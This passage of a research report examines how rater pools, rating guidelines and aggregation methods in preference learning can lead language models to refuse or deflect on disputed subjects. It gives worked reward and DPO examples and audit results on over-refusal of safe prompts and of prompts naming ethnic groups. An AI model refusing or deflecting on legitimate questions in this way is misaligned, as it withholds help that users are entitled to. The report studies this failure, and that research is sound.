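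Some differences appeared only when the researchers combined traits. East Asian women flagged conversations less often than their race and gender separately would suggest. South Asian women seemed to flag more often, but the interval includes no effect. Indigenous raters without a college education were an estimated three times or so as likely as comparable White raters to report a problem, but the interval runs from 0.8 to 15.7, which is too wide to support any conclusion.

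Individual differences were larger than nearly all of these. As the last row of the table shows, each standard deviation of personal strictness multiplies the odds by about 2.5, so the odds differ about sixfold between a rater one standard deviation above average and a rater one below. Adding demographic traits to the model hardly narrowed this spread. Those traits and the phase of the study in which people took part account for about 28% of the variation in ratings, compared with 60% when the model also includes the individual rater and conversation. If a developer hires only a few raters, the ratings will therefore depend more on how strict those people happen to be than on their demographics.

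*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) is a larger and better balanced study, of images. The researchers recruited 637 raters in 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three generations and five ethnicities. Their dataset, DIVE, contains 1,000 images that an AI model generated from provocative prompts, with the raters' scores for how harmful they found each one.

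The differences were real but small. A randomly chosen woman would give a higher harm score than a randomly chosen man with a probability of about 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The figure for a Black rater against a White one was 0.57. For Generation Z against Generation X it was only 0.503, which is statistically significant but too small to matter in practice. Agreement across the whole pool was low, at 0.24, but the researchers had favoured images on which earlier raters had split, so this figure overstates how much people disagree about images in general.

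Combinations of traits, such as race and age, mattered too. To measure how far a group shares a distinctive view, the researchers divided agreement within the group by agreement between the group and everyone else. Black raters scored 1.12 overall, but Black members of Generation Z scored 1.39 and Black millennials 1.30. Black members of Generation X scored 1.06, which was not significantly different from 1. A pool of raters balanced by race but mostly over 44 could miss this difference.

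The researchers also simulated replacing one five-person panel with another. Of the 450 images in the bias category, panels of Black, Latinx or South Asian raters each flagged 24 to 28 that panels drawn from everyone else would probably pass, so changing the panel's ethnicity changed the verdict on about 6% of the images. For most content, the choice of panel makes no difference, but the exceptions cluster in one subject, as one would expect if the make-up of the rater pool contributed to models avoiding whole topics.

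The researchers also asked people how harmful they found an image themselves and how harmful others would find it. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report on the same project, gives the average scores on a scale from 0 to 4. Both men and women expected others to find the images more harmful than they did themselves. Men's average rose from 0.85 for themselves to 1.24 for others, and women's from 1.08 to 1.33, so the gap between men and women shrank by more than half. Under Google's rule against contentious opinions, LaMDA's raters also had to judge how others would react. If people judge text as they do images, a rule like that makes the whole pool of raters more cautious and hides the differences within it.

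Training raters in a safety policy had no consistent effect on how cautious they were. In the image study, policy-trained raters often passed images in which the diverse pool saw bias. In DICES, by contrast, experts were more inclined than the diverse raters to call a conversation unsafe. The researchers in the image study had no demographic information about the trained raters, so they could not separate the effect of training from that of background.

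Neither study shows who objects to frank answers on disputed subjects. DICES included questions about political affiliation, but the analysis combined them with all the other questions. Neither study grouped people by politics or religion, which probably predict someone's reaction to an answer about abortion better than age or gender does.

### Asking people for their own opinion

The raters in these studies were looking for harm, which a vague, noncommittal answer rarely causes. Two other projects asked people which answers they liked, without giving them a rubric for what made an answer good.

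Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Project*, recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries. Participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and scored the answers according to their own taste. The researchers asked them to spend about a third of their effort on ordinary requests, a third on matters involving their values, and a third on controversial subjects. In a survey beforehand, participants rated how important different qualities in a model were to them, out of 100. Qualities such as factual accuracy averaged 86 to 89, while reflecting the participant's own values averaged only 54, with a wide spread of opinion (a standard deviation of 26). Many people evidently do not need a chatbot to agree with them, which is some reason to doubt that raters left to their own judgment would mark down every answer they disagreed with.

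Kirk and colleagues found that the ranking of models changed with the subject of the conversation and with who was judging. They also simulated letting a small group choose one model for everybody. Larger and more representative groups chose models that served the population better, and minorities gained most. Participants' identities also partly predicted which topics they raised. When raters write their own prompts, the choice of raters therefore affects which subjects get into the data, as well as how people judge them.

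Community Alignment, a larger project at Meta, collected 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*). The researchers first surveyed 15,000 people in the same countries, using 60 everyday requests such as help with writing or travel. For each request, participants chose among a balanced answer, two that leaned towards opposite values, and a language model's ordinary reply. Most sets of answers contrasted traditional or religious values with secular ones, or security with personal freedom. For a grieving user, for example, one answer might draw on faith, while a secular one might say that healing takes time.

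People's average scores clustered around the balanced position in all five countries, with many people on either side. These averages can't establish that most people want balance, because someone can score in the middle without ever choosing a balanced answer. For example, a participant who picks the balanced answer ten times scores exactly 0.5, and so does one who picks the religious answer five times and the secular one five times.

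The survey gives even less information about whether people want refusals. None of the answers written for it was a refusal, so people could not choose one. The requests were also mostly about everyday life, and someone who likes a balanced reply about travel may want a chatbot to be blunt about abortion, or to decline to discuss it. The survey shows that people disagree about the values they want in an answer, but not how many would prefer a summary of views, an opinion or a refusal on a controversial subject.

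For the question of silence, the most useful result from Zhang, Milli and colleagues is that raters usually choose between answers with similar values. The researchers gave 21 models the same requests, and nearly all the models leaned towards secular values and self-expression. Their English answers matched the preferences of only 41% of people. When a model produced four answers to a request in the usual way, at least one was traditional in outlook only 15% of the time. Telling the model to write four answers representing diverse values raised this to 60%. The researchers also tried to train models towards each set of values. They made almost no progress with the ordinary answers, even when they used PRISM's answers from 21 different models, but models trained on the more varied answers usually did better than the originals.

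The same problem could easily arise with frankness. If a model already deflects questions about abortion, all the candidate answers may be deflections, and a rater who would prefer a frank answer can't choose one. Recruiting a more diverse pool of raters would not fix this, because they would all be choosing from the same answers.

### Ratings without a preference behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that raters often don't hold the opinions their ratings seem to express. The discussion so far has assumed that they do. The paper draws on a long line of survey research showing that people answer questions they have no opinion on, and make up preferences on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

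Some people in PRISM rated nearly identical material more than once. In 136 of 683 such pairs, or 20%, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts, the same person's scores differed by that much in 36% of similar pairs. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

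The researchers then examined 44 cases of inconsistent ratings from PRISM in which the prompt, answer and model were identical. They judged that in 25 of them the rater had no real preference. For example, one rater gave the same friendly reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In another 14, they thought the rater had constructed a preference on the spot. All 44 cases were chosen for their inconsistency, so these proportions do not mean that most ratings lack a real preference.

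Some of the swings may be reasonable, because PRISM's participants saw four answers at once at the start of each conversation. The same greeting might score 100 beside three worse ones and 50 beside three better ones. Ghafouri and colleagues consider a different explanation, that raters were not paying attention, but report that the inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks.

In one case involving values, a user asked whether Kanye West was a good role model, and the model gave a neutral answer. The same person scored that answer 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. The researchers suggest that it could look either suitably balanced or evasive, depending on what the rater had in mind at the time. If many people are this undecided about neutral answers, an instruction to avoid taking sides could have a large effect on their scores, because it would lead them to see such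 answers as balanced. Two scores from one person are weak evidence for this, but it would be easy to test.

Raters' inconsistency was also related to how much harm they saw. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. On these data, a developer who dropped inconsistent raters as quality control would be left with a pool that sees more harm, and a model trained on that pool's ratings might become more cautious for a reason not found in the guidelines. Demographic and political traits explained little of the inconsistency, so a developer could not avoid the problem by recruiting from different groups.

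### Whose judgments AI graders reproduce

An AI grader can be much more consistent than a group of human raters and still agree with some of them more than others. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) tested this with GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The models judged whether online comments were toxic or offensive and rated the politeness of emails. The researchers compared the results with labels from people whose gender, race and education they knew.

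The estimated probability that a model would agree with a person varied little between groups, from 0.46 to 0.55. Models agreed more with White people about offensiveness and politeness, but more with non-White people in one of the toxicity datasets. The level of disagreement among people about a text predicted whether a model would agree with any one of them far better than that person's group did. Brown and colleagues conclude that the under-representation of particular groups is not a substantial concern.

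Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) report less reassuring results in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*. They tested 23 models on rating politeness, offensiveness and the intimacy of tweets. They compared each model's probabilities for the points on a five-point scale with the spread of labels within each demographic group, rather than checking whether the model gave the same label as a person. When the prompt contained no demographic information, the models generally came closest to White and college-educated people. Among instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow requests, the average gap between White and Black raters was equivalent to about a fifth of a step on the scale.

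These findings conflict less than they seem to. The two teams used some of the same data on offensiveness and politeness, and both found models closer to White raters on that data. Brown and colleagues grouped all non-White raters together, which could hide differences among Black, Asian and other raters. The teams mostly disagree about whether a gap of this size matters.

Telling the AI grader to judge as a member of a particular group would, in an attempt to correct the imbalance, may make the imbalance worse. When Occhipinti and colleagues asked instruction-tuned models to answer as a Black person, the results moved further from Black people's actual judgments, especially on offensiveness. Black raters found the comments somewhat more offensive than average, but the models exaggerated the difference by about half. Women's ratings were almost the same as the average, yet asking the models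 to answer as a woman still raised their offensiveness ratings. The models' ratings seem to reflect a stereotype of who takes offence.

In one example, four women rated a comment mocking men who pass laws about what women can do with their bodies. Two found it not offensive at all, one found it very offensive, and one was in the middle. When the researchers told Llama 70B to judge the comment as a woman, it assigned 84% probability to "not offensive at all". A developer who used the model in place of female raters would have missed this disagreement among women about a political subject.

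Demographic prompts do not always backfire. On politeness, they did not move the instruction-tuned models' ratings away from those of any minority group. In the DIVE project, when Rastogi and colleagues gave a small Gemma model the raters' demographic details, its correlation with their harm scores rose from 0.02 to 0.23. But the improvement was similar for every group, and 0.23 is still a weak correlation.

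AI graders may also differ from people in how they treat refusals. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that these graders consistently prefer one answer even where people are divided, and that in one benchmark they unduly penalized models for refusing unsafe requests or asking users to clarify vague ones. Training on such ratings would make a model less likely to refuse, at least on similar requests. The other studies of AI graders used tweets, comments, emails or images, so they reveal little about how a grader would choose between a frank and an evasive answer about abortion.

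### Why different ratings may still produce the same model

A large difference between groups may not change what a model learns. DICES and DIVE measured how strict people are, but preference data usually record only which of two answers someone prefers. Suppose a strict rater scores a frank answer about abortion 3 for harm and a bland one 1, while a lenient rater scores them 1 and 0. If both consider only harm, they will both choose the bland answer and produce the same training data.

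Strictness matters more when raters pass or fail each answer separately, as LaMDA's did, because a strict rater might fail a frank answer that a lenient one would pass. But other people's ratings may outweigh that judgment when they are combined, and the reward model may or may not extend it to other answers on the subject. To find out how much the difference between groups of raters affects the model, researchers would have to train the same model on each group's ratings and compare the results.

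## How several judgments become one label

Suppose five raters compare a frank answer about abortion with a refusal, and three of them prefer the refusal. The developer needs a rule for turning the five votes into training data for a reward model. *Unifying Data Perspectivism and Personalization* (2022) lists majority voting, averaging and adjudication as the usual choices. A developer can also discard the pair or keep all five votes. The choice hardly matters for questions where nearly all raters agree, but on abortion it can affect whether the model learns to refuse.

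### What each rule does to a disputed pair

Under a majority vote, the refusal wins. The label is the same as if all five raters had chosen it, so the reward model gets no information about how close the vote was. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) notes that many prominent projects have combined ratings this way, treating the minority votes as noise.

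Averaging preserves the split between raters. If they compared the two answers, the developer records that 60% preferred the refusal. *Leveraging Annotator Disagreement for Text Classification* (2024) calls this a soft label, as opposed to the hard label that a majority vote produces. If raters scored each answer separately, the developer averages the scores, which also reflect how strongly raters feel.

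In adjudication, an expert or a member of the developer's staff settles the dispute. Sometimes discussion is enough. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) describes an earlier project in which researchers comparing summaries agreed on about 65% to 80% of comparisons when working alone, and on about 95% after discussing them. Discussion is unlikely to settle a dispute about abortion as easily, so the label will probably depend on how the adjudicator reads the guidelines. An adjudicator who takes "avoid taking a position" to mean "refuse" could apply that reading to every disputed pair.

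Discarding disputed pairs leaves the reward model without training data on the subjects that divide people most. It then scores answers about abortion by what it learned from other subjects, perhaps from refusals to help with something dangerous or from full, direct answers about cookery and tax, with no data to correct it. Discarding these pairs can also reduce accuracy. In Gooding and Mansoor's tests on summaries, the best reward model was trained on a mixture of disputed and agreed comparisons.

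A developer that keeps every rating gives the reward model three examples in which the refusal wins and two in which it loses. With the standard training method, this has the same effect as recording the 60% share if every pair has the same number of ratings. Keeping every rating also lets the developer see who disagreed with whom.

Coyne uses the purpose of the ratings to decide who should be in the pool, and that purpose also affects which rule to use for combining them. A single winning label is usually enough if raters stand in for the developer, but a majority label discards information the developer needs if the goal is to learn what a community thinks.

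Zhang and colleagues mention in their study of disagreement that some developers want a model to refuse if any user thinks it should. This policy gives every rater a veto. If one person in ten favours refusing to discuss abortion, a randomly chosen panel of five has a 41% chance of including at least one person who does.

### The vote inside the reward model

Developers also combine judgments when only one person rates each pair. Different people judge different questions about abortion, for example, and the reward model has to fit all their choices with one set of scores. Xu, Santosh and Plank note in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* that the major public preference datasets contain either one person's judgment of each pair or a single consensus label.

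It usually does this with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer a reward r and assumes that

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. An answer whose reward is 1 higher than the other's wins 73% of the time, and one whose reward is 2 higher wins 88%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

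The model treats disagreement as random noise around a quality that everyone perceives. This assumption is wrong if half the raters support legal abortion and half oppose it, but the procedure still produces rewards. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that these rewards rank the answers by Borda count.

Borda count is a voting rule named after the 18th-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. Each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every rival ranked below it. Dividing by the number of voters and rivals gives the candidate's average win rate:

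Borda(a) = the average, over all rivals b, of P(a preferred to b)

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof of the theorem. It assumes unlimited data, an equal number of comparisons for every pair, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. When the model fits the data best, a small change in one answer's reward can't improve the fit. By calculus, this means each answer's predicted average win rate must equal its average win rate in the data. The prediction may be wrong for a particular pair, but each answer's errors cancel out across the answers it is compared with.

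Given the fitted rewards, an answer with a higher reward has a higher predicted average win rate against all the existing answers. An existing answer's Borda count equals this win rate, once we count a tie with itself. So ranking the answers by Borda count gives the same order as ranking them by reward.

The rule favours answers that are acceptable to many people. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example in which 60% of people prefer answer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 90% prefer B to C. A wins an average of 60% of its comparisons, but B wins 65%, the average of 40% against A and 90% against C. If A is a frank answer, B a bland one and C a poor one, the bland answer gets the highest reward even though most people prefer the frank one. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) points out that developers can adopt this voting rule without meaning to take a position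 on how to combine preferences.

Comparisons also don't record how strongly raters prefer one answer to another. In another example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students on applying to college, and most of its raters come from well-off families. They would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less, even though they aren't controversial. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but some poorer students never learn how they could afford college.

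### From a small lead to a habit

A reward is only a score. During reinforcement learning, the developer adjusts the model to earn a high average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, which is the model's behaviour before this stage. The penalty is β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If training finds the best possible solution, the probability of each answer y is

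π(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where π_ref is the reference policy and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute this formula into the objective. The objective becomes a constant minus β times the KL divergence between the model's policy and π, so it is highest when the two are the same. Direct preference optimization aims for the same solution.

The formula divides the reward by β inside an exponential, so a small β can turn a slight preference into near-certainty. In an invented example, a model can answer "Should abortion be legal?" by arguing for, arguing against or refusing, and raters rank the answers as follows.

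| Share of raters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | For | Refusal | Against |
| 45% | Against | Refusal | For |
| 5% | Refusal | For | Against |
| 5% | Refusal | Against | For |

The 45% of raters who oppose legal abortion and the 10% who want a refusal prefer the refusal to the argument for legal abortion, so the refusal wins 55% of those comparisons. It also wins 55% of its comparisons with the argument against legal abortion, for the same reason. Each argument wins half of its comparisons with the other. The Bradley-Terry model fits these figures exactly if both arguments have a reward of 0 and the refusal has a reward of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20.

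Suppose the reference policy gives each of the three answers a third of the time. At β = 0.1, the refusal's weight grows by a factor of e^2.007, or about 7.4, and refusals become 7.4/9.4 = 79% of outputs. At β = 0.05, they become 96.5%. Refusals reach these shares even though only 10% of raters ranked the refusal first and nobody told the raters to avoid controversy.

The aggregation rule can push this further. The next table assumes that three randomly chosen raters judge each pair and that β is 0.1.

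| Rule | Refusal's reward lead | Refusals after training |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating, or record the share | 0.20 | 79% |
| Majority vote | 0.30 | 91% |
| Keep only unanimous pairs | 0.60 | 99.5% |

A majority of a three-person panel will prefer the refusal to a given argument 57% of the time, slightly more often than a single rater would. Requiring unanimity has a stronger effect. All three raters prefer the refusal 17% of the time and the argument 9% of the time, so the refusal wins almost two-thirds of the pairs that are kept. Only about a quarter of pairs are kept, compared with 86% on a subject where each rater has a 95% chance of choosing the same answer. With small panels, discarding disputed pairs therefore makes abortion rarer in the data and exaggerates the raters' slight lean towards refusals. With panels of 20, fewer than one abortion pair in 100,000 would be kept, and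 the model would learn nothing directly about the subject.

Averaging scores could reverse the outcome. Suppose the 45% of people on each side give their own side's argument 5 out of 5, the refusal 2 and the opposing argument 1, while the remaining 10% give the refusal 5 and each argument 3. Each argument still loses 55% of its comparisons with the refusal. But the refusal averages 2.3 and each argument averages 3.0, so a developer who trained on average scores would get a more opinionated model. If the two sides gave the refusal 4 instead of 2, it would average 4.1 and win. The comparisons would be the same in both cases, and Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average score from comparisons alone.

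### A better compromise

The refusal wins this contest because it is the only compromise available. Now add a balanced survey that every rater ranks second. The 90% of raters who take a side prefer it to the refusal, and the other rankings stay the same. These are the percentages of comparisons that each answer wins:

| Answer | Against "for" | Against "against" | Against refusal | Against survey | Average |
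|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 55% | 55% | 90% | – | 67% |
| For | – | 50% | 45% | 45% | 47% |
| Against | 50% | – | 45% | 45% | 47% |
| Refusal | 55% | 55% | – | 10% | 40% |

The refusal has gone from first place to last. With all pairs sampled equally, the survey gets a reward of about 0.63 and the refusal about −0.21, relative to 0 for the two arguments. If the reference policy gives each answer a quarter of the time, at β = 0.1 the survey rises to 99.6% of outputs, even though it is nobody's first choice, and refusals fall to about one in 4,000.

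So the theory predicts compromise on disputed subjects. It predicts a refusal only if the raters see no better compromise, or if the guidelines lead them to mark a better one down. In this example, the survey and the refusal do equally well against the two arguments, so their ranking depends only on which one more raters prefer. If a rule about length or caution leads more than half the raters to prefer the refusal, the refusal gets the highest reward again.

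Majority voting ranks the refusal higher here than averaging does. Halpern and colleagues explain that taking a majority vote on each pair before training replaces Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many others they beat, regardless of the margins. With a large panel, the survey beats all three other answers and the refusal beats two, so the refusal comes second instead of last. If the survey is later removed, for instance by a filter, the refusal ranks first.

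### How far the assumptions hold

Real datasets rarely compare every pair equally often, and *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) warns that the match with Borda count can then fail. Suppose raters compare both the survey and the refusal with the two arguments, but never compare the survey with the refusal. The survey and the refusal each win 55% of their comparisons, so each gets a reward of 0.20. At β = 0.1, starting from equal shares, the model refuses 44% of the time. The raters' opinions are unchanged, but the developer never asked them to choose between the survey and the refusal, and 90% of them would have rejected the refusal.

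If the developer instead draws both answers at random from what the model tends to write, the reward depends on an answer's average win rate against the model's usual output. Halpern and colleagues describe how paraphrases of one answer then count as separate rivals and can change the scores of the others. In the example, the refusal ranks below the two arguments if a quarter of the candidate answers are surveys, but above them if surveys make up less than an eighth. One remedy is to give less weight to answers that closely resemble many others, but someone then has to decide what counts as close.

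The reference policy also matters, and *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero, 2026) treats it as part of the voting rule. The paper shows that direct preference optimization puts answers in Borda order if everyone gives a full ranking and the model starts with equal probabilities. If the model instead starts by refusing half the time, writing a survey 1% of the time and otherwise arguing for one side or the other, the rewards from the four-answer example still raise surveys to 90% of outputs at β = 0.1. At β = 0.5, surveys reach only 4%, and the model refuses 39% of the time. An answer that the model never writes stays at zero whatever its reward, because the formula multiplies by its starting probability. The lack of variety in models' candidate answers is therefore a problem here as well as when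 raters choose between them.

The rewards may not have finite values. Holliday and colleagues give the condition for finite values, which is that the answers cannot be split into two groups such that no rater ever prefers an answer in the lower group to one in the upper group. In OpenAI's CoVal dataset, which records how people ranked sets of answers, 1,320 of 1,399 sets met this condition. Majority labels can easily violate it. If a large panel makes the refusal win every recorded comparison in the three-answer example, raising the refusal's reward always improves the fit, so the reward keeps growing unless something else in training limits it.

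The example also treats raters as independent draws from a population. OpenAI deliberately departed from that when it screened InstructGPT's raters, since its researchers, as Coyne notes, described the aim as aligning the model to their own preferences. Shared guidelines pull raters in the same direction, and adding more raters can't average that out. Suppose an instruction to avoid controversy leads one in ten raters on each side to put the refusal first in the three-answer example. Only 9% of all raters have changed their ranking, but the refusal's win rate rises from 55% to 59.5%, and refusals at β = 0.1 rise from 79% to 96% of outputs. Raters may also vote tactically. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that under Borda count, people can sometimes gain by ranking a strong rival to their favorite answer lower than they think it deserves.

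The raters' instructions can cause silence on particular topics only if the reward model can tell topics apart. If it learned only that raters slightly prefer refusals in general, it would make the language model more evasive about everything. Siththaranjan and colleagues came across evidence that reward models can make such distinctions while using an Anthropic dataset in which raters had judged some pairs of answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Most of the harmlessness prompts were attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and the reward models learned to recognize them and apply the matching standard. The researchers had to relabel half the data to prevent this. But the difference between a question about abortion and one about Sunday trading is less obvious than the difference between a request for criminal advice and a request for a recipe.

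The theorem also assumes that each answer can have any score, whereas what a reward model learns from one answer affects its scores for others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple kind of reward model can rank two answers in the opposite order from every rater, because it has to fit many other comparisons with the same few parameters. Reward models may also exaggerate narrow leads. Zhang and colleagues found that their reward models favoured one answer about as decisively when raters had disagreed as when they had agreed, even after training on every individual rating. If that happened with abortion, the refusal's lead would be larger than 0.20, and the language model would refuse more often than calculated.

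### Proposed remedies

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a remedy called distributional preference learning, which gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single score. One version predicts a mean and a variance, and another assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores. A refusal that everyone finds mediocre and an argument that half the raters love and half hate could have the same average score, but the argument would have a much wider spread.

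The method can detect when raters were applying different standards, even if nobody recorded which standard each rater used. In the mean-and-variance version, the text of the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores when the researchers trained only on helpfulness judgments, 77% when they trained only on harmlessness judgments, and 53% when they trained on a mixture of both. The same test might reveal that some raters had read "do not take sides" as "do not discuss", which Siththaranjan and colleagues' framework would treat as another hidden difference between raters. Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models that predict distributions. These were better than standard reward models at distinguishing pairs of answers that raters disagreed about from pairs they agreed about, scoring 0.16 higher on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

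Developers must still decide how to use the spread, and one option would make refusals more likely. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their models on 187 prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. A standard reward model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful response above the safe one 25% of the time. Judging each response by the bottom of its predicted range cut this to 13% in the ten-score version, with only a small loss of accuracy on ordinary requests. This helps with dangerous requests, but on abortion it would penalize any answer that some raters hate. In the earlier example, each argument's lowest score is 1 and the refusal's is 2, so this method would rank the refusal first despite its lower average.

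Another proposal, Nash learning from human feedback, does not use a single reward scale. It looks for a policy whose answers people would prefer, on average, to those of any rival policy. One advantage is that it can handle cycles, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that such cycles become almost certain as the pool of raters grows. But Halpern and colleagues note that if one answer beats every rival by a majority, the basic version of the method always selects that answer. In the three-answer example, the model would refuse every time unless a penalty kept it near the reference policy. Once the survey was available, the model would always give that instead.

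The distributional models and several other remedies work better if developers keep a record of each rater's judgments. Xu and colleagues urge them to publish these records, as the builders of HelpSteer2 eventually did. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) describes training a separate classifier on each person's labels, but this takes a lot of computation with many raters, and a majority vote among the classifiers would hide the disagreement again. Halpern and colleagues discuss fitting a small set of reward models whose combined choices match the raters' split. If the developer picked one of these at random for each conversation, the abortion model would refuse about 10% of the time and otherwise argue for one side or the other, so two users could ask the same question and get opposite opinions. Showing each user the answers favoured by every reward model would come closer to a balanced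 survey, even if no rater had ever seen one.

Records of individual raters help most if each person judges more than one pair. If each person makes only one comparison, an even split between the arguments for and against legal abortion could mean that raters are indifferent or that two camps strongly disagree. Halpern and colleagues report that, under fairly mild assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the kinds of rater in the pool and how common each is.

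## What audits of preference datasets have found

The examples above used invented votes. Real preference data are harder to interpret because they usually record which answer won but not why. Most developers also keep their data private, so researchers have studied the few public datasets by reading samples, training small models on the data, and estimating which features of an answer correlate with winning.

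### "Harmless", as the crowdworkers understood it

Siththaranjan and colleagues found reward models switching between two standards in Anthropic's 2022 Helpful and Harmless dataset. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) count more than 1,000 citations of the dataset and more than 200 models trained on it.

The helpful part makes up about 73% of the data. For this part, crowdworkers asked a model for advice or assistance and chose the more helpful of two answers, considering quality, completeness and accuracy. For the harmless part, they tried to provoke the model into saying something harmful and chose the more harmful of two answers, and the other became the preferred answer. Anthropic asked them to consider only harm and left "harm" undefined, hoping to get more varied data.

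Although these instructions don't mention controversy, asking raters to compare two answers on harm alone favours evasion even more than an instruction to take no side, because an evasive answer is rarely the more harmful of the two.

Crowdworkers had very different ideas of what counted as harmful. Chehbouni and colleagues sorted the prompts into ten clusters, including theft, violence, drugs, privacy and racist language. One cluster contained irrelevant questions, such as whether time flows only forward. Every pair had the same weight in training, whether it concerned a violent crime or alphabet soup. None of the ten clusters is about politics, religion or abortion, although some conversations touch on political subjects.

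The researchers then read about 4,200 of the 42,000 preferred answers in the harmless part.

| Category | Share | What the preferred answer did |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 11.8% | Refused for safety reasons, or explained why the subject was harmful |
| Unhelpful | 44.5% | Produced nonsense, repeated the question, failed to understand it or asked for more information |
| Harmful | 43.7% | Complied or expressed a harmful opinion, but the alternative was worse |

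The boundaries between these categories are unclear. When the researchers labelled 400 conversations a second time, agreement was only moderate (0.50, where 0 is chance), though the overall shares hardly changed. In one case, the model said it would rather Black Lives Matter were less confrontational, which one reader called harmful and the other acceptable.

Many of the unhelpful answers would count as deflections by this report's definition. When asked about the "gayest thing" it had ever seen, the model apologized and said it still didn't understand the question. It may have been confused, since it was weak by later standards, but a model trained on that answer learns to say it doesn't understand, whether or not it does. Some of the acceptable answers were also deflections. When a user asked why old people were so fragile and dirty, the assistant offered to discuss the user's anger.

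Clearer definitions might have reduced the number of empty answers. Raters for BeaverTails, a later dataset, checked answers against 14 listed categories of harm, and Chehbouni and colleagues estimate that 19% of its harmless conversations are unhelpful. But that estimate comes from an imperfect automatic classifier, and the answers being rated may have been better.

### What small models learned from the data

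To test how the dataset affects models, the same researchers trained three older models on it using direct preference optimization. They chose models without extensive safety training so that they could attribute any refusals to the data. They trained each model on the helpful part alone, on the full dataset, and on a filtered version that excluded prompts containing any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young".

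The researchers tested the models on XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts, many of them worded like dangerous ones, and 200 unsafe prompts. Each model answered every prompt 25 times, and they counted refusals by searching the answers for phrases such as "I'm sorry".

| Model | Prompts | Helpful part only | Full dataset | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | Safe | 0.1% | 33.7% | 23.2% |
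| GPT-2 large | Unsafe | 0.1% | 61.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Safe | 0.1% | 16.0% | 17.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Unsafe | 1.4% | 44.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | Safe | 0.1% | 26.0% | 21.4% |
| OPT 2.7B | Unsafe | 1.0% | 62.5% | 59.3% |

Adding the harmless part made the models refuse far more unsafe prompts, as Anthropic intended, but it also made them refuse between a sixth and a third of the safe ones. Many of these "refusals" were claims not to understand the prompt, like those in the data. For example, Pythia responded to a question about how to terminate a contract by saying that it didn't understand and asking the user to rephrase. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of GPT-2's answers after training on the full dataset, compared with 0.1% after training on the helpful part alone.

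Refusal rates also varied widely by identity term. Chehbouni and colleagues took 25 safe prompts built around absurd discriminatory questions and inserted each of the 50 identity terms in turn. GPT-2, trained on the full dataset, refused 92% of the time when the prompt named African Americans and 88% when it named Hispanic people, compared with 30% for "young" and 20% for "older".

This comes close to directly measuring the model's avoidance of particular subjects, since only the name of the group changed. It doesn't show how often the model would refuse an ordinary question about Hispanic history, because the prompts were so odd.

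No guideline required the crowdworkers to steer the model away from any ethnic group. The most likely explanation is the prompts they wrote. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more common in the harmless part of the data, where crowdworkers tried to provoke the model and often preferred evasive answers, while "old" and "young" were more common in the helpful part. A model trained on such data can learn to treat a group's name as a sign that a prompt is harmful.

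The filtered dataset partly supports this explanation. Filtering removed only 4% of the training pairs, but GPT-2's refusals of safe prompts fell by almost a third, and refusals on the identity test fell for nearly every term. OPT's refusals of safe prompts fell less, and Pythia's rose slightly. All three models still refused at least 17% of safe prompts, so identity terms explain only part of the excess caution. The models are tiny by current standards, and a larger one might distinguish a slur from an innocent mention of the same group.

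### Does refusing help an answer win?

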